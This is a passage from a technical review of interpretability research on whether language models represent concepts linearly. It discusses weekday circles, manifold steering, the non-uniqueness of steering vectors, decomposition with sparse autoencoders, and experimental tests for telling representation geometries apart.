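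A circular feature can satisfy the second claim. A point's direction from the centre of the circle gives the day, and its distance from the centre gives the intensity. Olah argued that probing and steering still count as evidence for linearity, because they usually target one meaning chosen in advance, and that meaning has a direction. He thought that whether features are linear mattered far more than how many dimensions they have. If representations weren't linear, it would be "back to the drawing board", whereas most interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features.

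Engels and colleagues agreed and changed their title. In the ICLR 2025 version, they describe their circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, though not a one-dimensional one. Lying in a subspace is a weak requirement on its own, since any seven points fit into a space of at most seven dimensions. Olah's conditions about adding and scaling are more demanding.

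*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) describes an encoding that violates the scaling condition. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and store it in a single activation. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 dimensions, encoded a token's position in the size of its vector. Scaling the vector down changes the token's encoded position rather than how strongly the token is present.

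A toy version with two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), shows how this works. The network stores the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of it:

| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

To find the second token, the network can output the first, subtract its vector, and read what remains. A linear probe can't find it, because the four activations lie on a straight line in the order shown and the second token alternates between a and b along that line, so no single threshold separates the a's from the b's. Yet adding a fixed steering vector, (0.1, −0.1), changes the second token from b to a whichever token comes first.

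The trained networks behaved similarly. In the 64-dimensional network, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token with another by adding the difference between two learned vectors, scaled for the position, and succeeded 87% of the time. They also tried swapping the contents of linear subspaces, assuming that each position had its own, and succeeded 0% of the time. In the 1,024-dimensional network, the subspace method succeeded 100% of the time, but adding scaled vectors still worked in 94% of cases. As with Othello-GPT, edits based on the wrong description of the code could still succeed.

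This is a clear counterexample to the claim that all neural networks use only linear codes, but it may be weak evidence about language models. The code is suited to recalling a sequence in order, and it appeared in small recurrent networks, not transformers. The researchers suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since transformers have to fit many features into a limited space, but the researchers didn't test this.

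### Steering along a curve

If the days lie on a circle, a straight path between two of them leaves the circle. In the seven-day example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre and far from every day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested how such a path affects the output of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in calendar order. This curve is an activation manifold, a shape on which the model's natural activations for a concept are supposed to lie.

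They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. On a straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, which they call "teleportation". In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any expected answer near the middle of the path. When they followed the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order.

They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. For each concept they also fitted a curve through the model's output distributions, and checked how well distances between activations predicted distances along this output curve. The correlations were:

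| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The most surprising result is that ages lie along a bent curve in this layer. Age is a single quantity that increases steadily, so it seems ideally suited to being represented by a direction.

Some of the curve's advantage comes from how Wurgaft and colleagues built it. It passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it from Monday to Thursday passes through activations that normally produce those answers. Three straight steps, each from one day to the next, would pass through them too. The high correlations also come partly from how the curves were built, because both pass through the same values in the same order, and the distance along each curve is the sum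 of the steps between neighbours.

A second experiment depends less on the fitted curve. The researchers started from a natural sequence of output distributions and searched for activations that would reproduce it. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were (for weekdays, an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42). This is good evidence that a single straight line is a poor path through several values of a concept, but it doesn't show that the points between two neighbouring days represent anything.

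### A ring or seven spokes?

Olah suggested that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation from Monday towards Tuesday, and "winter" fell between December and January. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the weekday circle is better described as seven separate states.

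One experiment used prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording varied in five steps from certainty about one day to certainty about the other. If the model represented uncertainty by mixing the two days, an even split between Monday and Wednesday should put the activation at Tuesday's angle, whether the activation moved around the ring or straight across it.

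That didn't happen for days two or three apart. Activations stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. When the wording favoured neither day, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt left no uncertainty. As the wording shifted to favour the other day, most activations were at that day's angle, and they moved back outwards. The pattern held in five other sets of prompts, including ones that gave percentages. Neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly. Gupta and colleagues took these measurements at the full stop, so the model might represent uncertainty differently elsewhere in the sentence.

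Time of day didn't fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle either. Later hours moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees towards the next day, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the time that the model predicted for an event by less than two minutes. Steering it the same distance along the average difference between "late" and "early", after removing the part that ran along the circle, changed the predicted time by one to two hours. In these tests, time of day behaved much more like an ordinary direction than like a position on the weekday circle.

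They also repeated the steering around the ring at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, even on the prompts from the manifold-steering study. Llama's later layers were 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the ring between days as at the days themselves, compared with 6.7 times for Mistral and only 1.3 times for GPT-2 XL. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw may therefore occur because layer 28 is close to the output, where changes in the activation translate fairly directly into changes in word scores.

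Gupta and colleagues took about 33,000 excerpts from web pages that each ended in a day of the week, and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the context shifted the activations for all seven days together but left their positions relative to each other mostly unchanged. The vector from Monday to Tuesday should therefore be similar in many sentences. This may be why steering between two particular days can be reliable even though no single vector moves every day to the next.

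In these results, the days still share a plane and no single direction runs through them all, so the objection to the strong form stands if the concept is "day of the week". But the results make the exception look less radical, because seven spokes whose length reflects certainty are close to Olah's picture of rays. A defender of one-dimensional features could say that the model has seven of them, one for each day, which overlap because neighbouring days appear in similar text. This would be harder to say of a continuous ring, which would need infinitely many features. Weekdays may also be unusually favourable to this defence because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

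## What can a steering experiment show about how a concept is represented?

Successful steering does not show what shape a representation has. A vector that changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" can work whether the weekdays lie on a line, around a ring or at the ends of seven spokes. Success also does not identify the concept's direction, because very different vectors can have the same effect on the output. Failure is inconclusive too, because steering can fail even in a model that represents the concept as a direction.

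### Many vectors, one effect

Suppose an experimenter adds αv to an activation in a middle layer. If the change is small, the scores of the possible next words shift by approximately

αJv

where J is a matrix of sensitivities. Each entry in J is the rate at which one word's score rises as one coordinate of the activation increases. Any part of v that J sends to zero has no effect on the output. Take a toy model with three-dimensional activations and two output words, in which J has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) both shift the scores by (2, 1), although they are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04.

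Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a proof that steering vectors are not unique. If v works, then v plus any vector that J sends to zero works equally well. The proof treats the later layers as linear for small changes and assumes that J sends some nonzero vectors to zero. J may not send any of them exactly to zero, because a language model has far more output words than activation coordinates. J also differs between prompts, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice many directions have almost no effect on any prompt.

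They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with difference-in-means vectors for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and used separate classifiers to score the resulting text. On average, the extra vector changed the scores by 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. By a common convention, a difference below 0.2 is negligible.

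These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The random vectors had a length of 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't say how long v was. If v was much longer, the random vectors hardly changed it. Venkatesh and Kurapath also plot the trait scores at several steering strengths, but they don't say how much v changed the scores compared with no steering, in the same units as the 0.12 difference. That difference is small if v's effect was 2, but not if it was 0.2. In another of their experiments, the same comparison gave differences of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

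When Venkatesh and Kurapath used vectors perpendicular to v and of the same length, the next-word scores moved 54 to 105% as much as they had under steering. They suggest that these changes were incoherent and averaged out across words without shifting the trait. That may be right, but it would mean that the trait scores are too coarse to register the changes, not that J maps the perpendicular vectors to zero.

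In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using seven prompt formats for each. Some formats included instructions or worked examples, and some already contained the answer. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but all seven formats shifted the model towards the intended answers on average, and none clearly did best. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can't both be the model's single direction for a behaviour, so a vector's success at steering doesn't show that it is that direction.

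This is evidence that steering vectors are not unique, but it is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. If a model represents formality as a direction u, then u plus a component that has no effect on behaviour will steer the model as well as u does. A researcher who sees only the change in behaviour can't tell which of the two vectors they added.

### Do steering vectors contain the concept's own feature?

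Another approach is to examine the vector itself. The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder contains candidate directions for thousands of concepts, so one can check whether a steering vector for a concept includes the matching entry. Shukla proposed this as a test of the hypothesis in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026) and ran it on Gemma-2-2B-IT with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers. Unlike many steering benchmarks, *AxBench* (2025), one of Shukla's two sources of concepts, is suitable for this test because it takes its concepts from the labels of autoencoder features, so each concept has a feature it ought to match.

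The feature for a vector's concept was among the top 20 in the vector's decomposition at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance for any method at any layer. Gradient-trained vectors changed behaviour the most but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors from analytical methods seemed to align better with the feature dictionary, but mainly with features for formatting and syntax.

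One reply is that sparse autoencoders are bad at decomposing steering vectors. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, had already identified two reasons. An autoencoder computes how strongly each feature is present as

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

where W and b are learned and σ turns negative values into zeros. Researchers train it on whole activations, but a steering vector is a difference between activations and is usually much shorter, so b can swamp Wx. Mayne and colleagues decomposed a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and the strongest feature had a value of 95.04. For a vector of zeros, which contains no concept at all, the same feature had a value of 89.06. Lengthening the steering vector doesn't solve the problem, because the subtraction has removed components that all activations share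 and that b normally offsets.

The other reason is that the autoencoder can't assign a negative amount of a feature. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without corrigibility. The steering vector should contain negative amounts of these, but the autoencoder sets them to zero. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets of activations and then subtracting the results.

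It is also unclear which feature should match. A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it, which may differ from the text the model writes when a researcher adds the feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled steering scores on AxBench.

A low recovery rate may therefore reflect the autoencoder or its labels as much as the steering vector. These problems don't as easily explain why the most effective vectors were nearly perpendicular to the concept features, because the angle between two vectors doesn't depend on b. Shukla's results give good reason to doubt that a working vector is the concept's own direction, but much less reason to doubt that the concept has a direction.

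### Probes and steering vectors are different objects

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues, as Park, Nief and colleagues also did, that a probe w measures activations while a steering vector v moves them. On this basis, it objects that researchers often treat an accurate probe and a working steering vector as two pieces of evidence for the same direction.

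The cosine between a probe and a steering vector depends partly on the units of the activations. Suppose the probe w and the steering vector v are both (1, 1), and we then multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10. v must become (10, 1) to describe the same step, and w must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. Their dot product is still 2, so the step still raises the reading by 2, but their cosine has fallen from 1 to 0.20. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under all such changes. One has to choose a measure of length and angle first, as Park, Choe and Veitch did with the causal inner product.

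An accurate probe doesn't guarantee successful steering. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a linear probe that was more than 93% accurate at every layer of a model. Adding the difference in means in the early layers still had no effect on the probability of the target word, even though the information was linearly readable there.

### What does failure show?

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that steering is unreliable. They made difference-in-means vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured how steering strength affected the gap between the model's scores for the intended answer and the other answer. In several datasets, steering shifted the gap toward the other answer on almost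 half of the questions.

The answer format explained some of this variation. Steering worked better when the intended answer was "B" in some datasets and "A" in others, although the researchers had balanced the two in the training data. When they inserted new instructions into the prompts, most vectors still worked but a few failed.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of samples, with rates from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Steering worked better when the activation differences between contrasting training examples pointed in similar directions from pair to pair, and when the activations of the two classes separated cleanly along the line between their averages. In his thesis, Braun attributes unreliable steering to using a straight direction for behaviours that models often represent non-linearly.

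But the same symptoms can occur when a concept does have a direction. Suppose honesty is the direction (1, 0) and answer length is (0, 1), and the honest examples happen to be longer. The difference in means might be (1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the honesty direction. Adding it would change length twice as much as honesty, even though the model represents honesty linearly. Better prompts, with honest and dishonest examples matched for length, would fix this.

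*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* examines this possibility with synthetic data. The researchers first measured a signal-to-noise ratio for real steering vectors:

|v|² / (variance with the property + variance without it)

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked. A synthetic test then used artificial activations, made by adding a known concept direction to a random mixture of other features. The concept was linear by construction, but the difference in means sometimes recovered its direction badly, and the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the quality of the recovery. A low ratio can therefore mean that other features have contaminated the estimate. The test involved no steering, so it shows only that contamination is a possible explanation for the failures in real models.

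The layer also matters. Billa applied the unembedding vectors to activations in earlier layers and measured how often the correct answer already scored highest. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers in five models, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models but at least 0.84 in the other three.

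In one demonstration, Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris. Adding a steering vector at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the middle of the network, steering had no effect. An experimenter who tried only the middle layer might have concluded that the model had no direction for Paris.

Billa goes too far in describing concepts in these intermediate layers as non-linearly encoded when a small non-linear network can extract the answer but the unembedding vectors can't. The unembedding vectors are only one set of linear probes, and Billa's own trained probe found a linear separation in layers where steering did nothing. Tan and colleagues more cautiously listed non-linear representation as one possible reason why some behaviours were hard to steer, alongside poor datasets and the possibility that the model represents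 what people consider one behaviour as several.

### Does behaviour change with strength as predicted?

The S-shaped response curve in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* depends on adding αv raising the log-odds by the same amount, aα, whatever the prompt. The researchers combined this with a model of how examples in the prompt change behaviour, which gives a more demanding prediction:

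log-odds = aα + b + cNᵏ

Here N is the number of examples, and a, b, c and k are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The effects of steering and examples should add up, so a stronger vector should reduce the number of examples needed to produce a behaviour by a predictable amount.

They tested this with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona, then asked whether it would say various statements. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to make the persona's answer more likely than the alternative, with a correlation of 0.97.

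This result is some of the best evidence that steering offers for the hypothesis. The softmax guarantees that log-odds respond linearly at the final layer, but nothing guarantees a linear response at an intermediate layer. Any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, so the straight line alone is weak evidence. The same value of a also worked for every number of examples, which is stronger evidence.

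The prediction held only over a moderate range of strengths, and steering typically worked in only one or a few layers. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which can follow a smooth curve even if many of the individual responses don't. The derivation predicts the same shift for each prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the wide variation Tan and colleagues found between individual questions, including shifts in opposite directions.

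*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain this variation while keeping the idea of concept directions. It drops only the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions cannot be perpendicular to each other.

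In this account, each input has its own axis, which runs from its current activation to one that would express the concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many inputs usually won't line up with this axis, and its sideways part can make the concept appear earlier or later, depending on its direction. The axis and the sideways directions together form the cylinder in the paper's title. Many mixtures of overlapping concepts can produce the same axis, so knowing the axis isn't enough to tell which sideways directions will help.

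Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of a steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. Inputs with similar axes did not respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). This is consistent with their account, but also with almost any theory in which the response depends on something other than the axis, including one with non-linear representations.

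Overlap alone also can't explain why steering affects inputs differently. If a linear readout w measures the concept, adding αv changes the reading by the same amount, αw·v, for every input, however much the directions overlap. The differences must have another source, such as non-linear computation in later layers or different starting points. Gao and colleagues have shown that unreliable steering doesn't necessarily rule out concept directions, but their experiments don't establish that overlap causes the unreliability.

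### Which tests separate the possibilities?

An experimenter can learn more by combining tests. Steering with a random vector of the same length as v shows whether the direction matters or whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Measuring other outputs shows whether v changes only the intended concept. For example, Billa divided the gain in the target word's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts.

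Removing a direction tests whether the model depends on it. If u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the edit is

x′ = x − (x·u)u

In a study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector, then tested both adding it to activations and removing its direction from them. Both edits worked, and they concluded that a single direction controls refusal. Yao and colleagues object that this combined conclusion is stronger than either edit supports, because the vector's length matters when the vector is added but not when its direction is removed. Removal is more informative if the experimenter then trains a new probe on what remains, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. On the weekday circle, for example, the seven days would still have different second coordinates after the first coordinate was removed.

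| Test | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint success: the output changes as intended | A vector that affects the behaviour from one that doesn't | Whether the concept is a direction, a curve or a set of separate states |
| Random vectors of the same length | An effect of this direction from an effect of any large disturbance | Whether other, quite different vectors work equally well |
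| Off-target effects | A vector for one concept from a mixture of several | How many dimensions the concept has |
| Transfer to new contexts | A shared direction from a quirk of the training prompts | Whether the vector links only two values, such as Monday and Tuesday |
| Removal of the direction, followed by a new probe | A direction that the model needs from one that merely can influence it, and a single direction from several | Whether the edit caused general damage, unless removing random directions has less effect |
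| Response to strength, measured for each input | A constant shift in log-odds from a threshold or a response that depends on the input | Whether a curved representation only looks straight over the tested range |
| Intermediate values | Values in order along a line from a curve or separate states | Anything about concepts with only two values |
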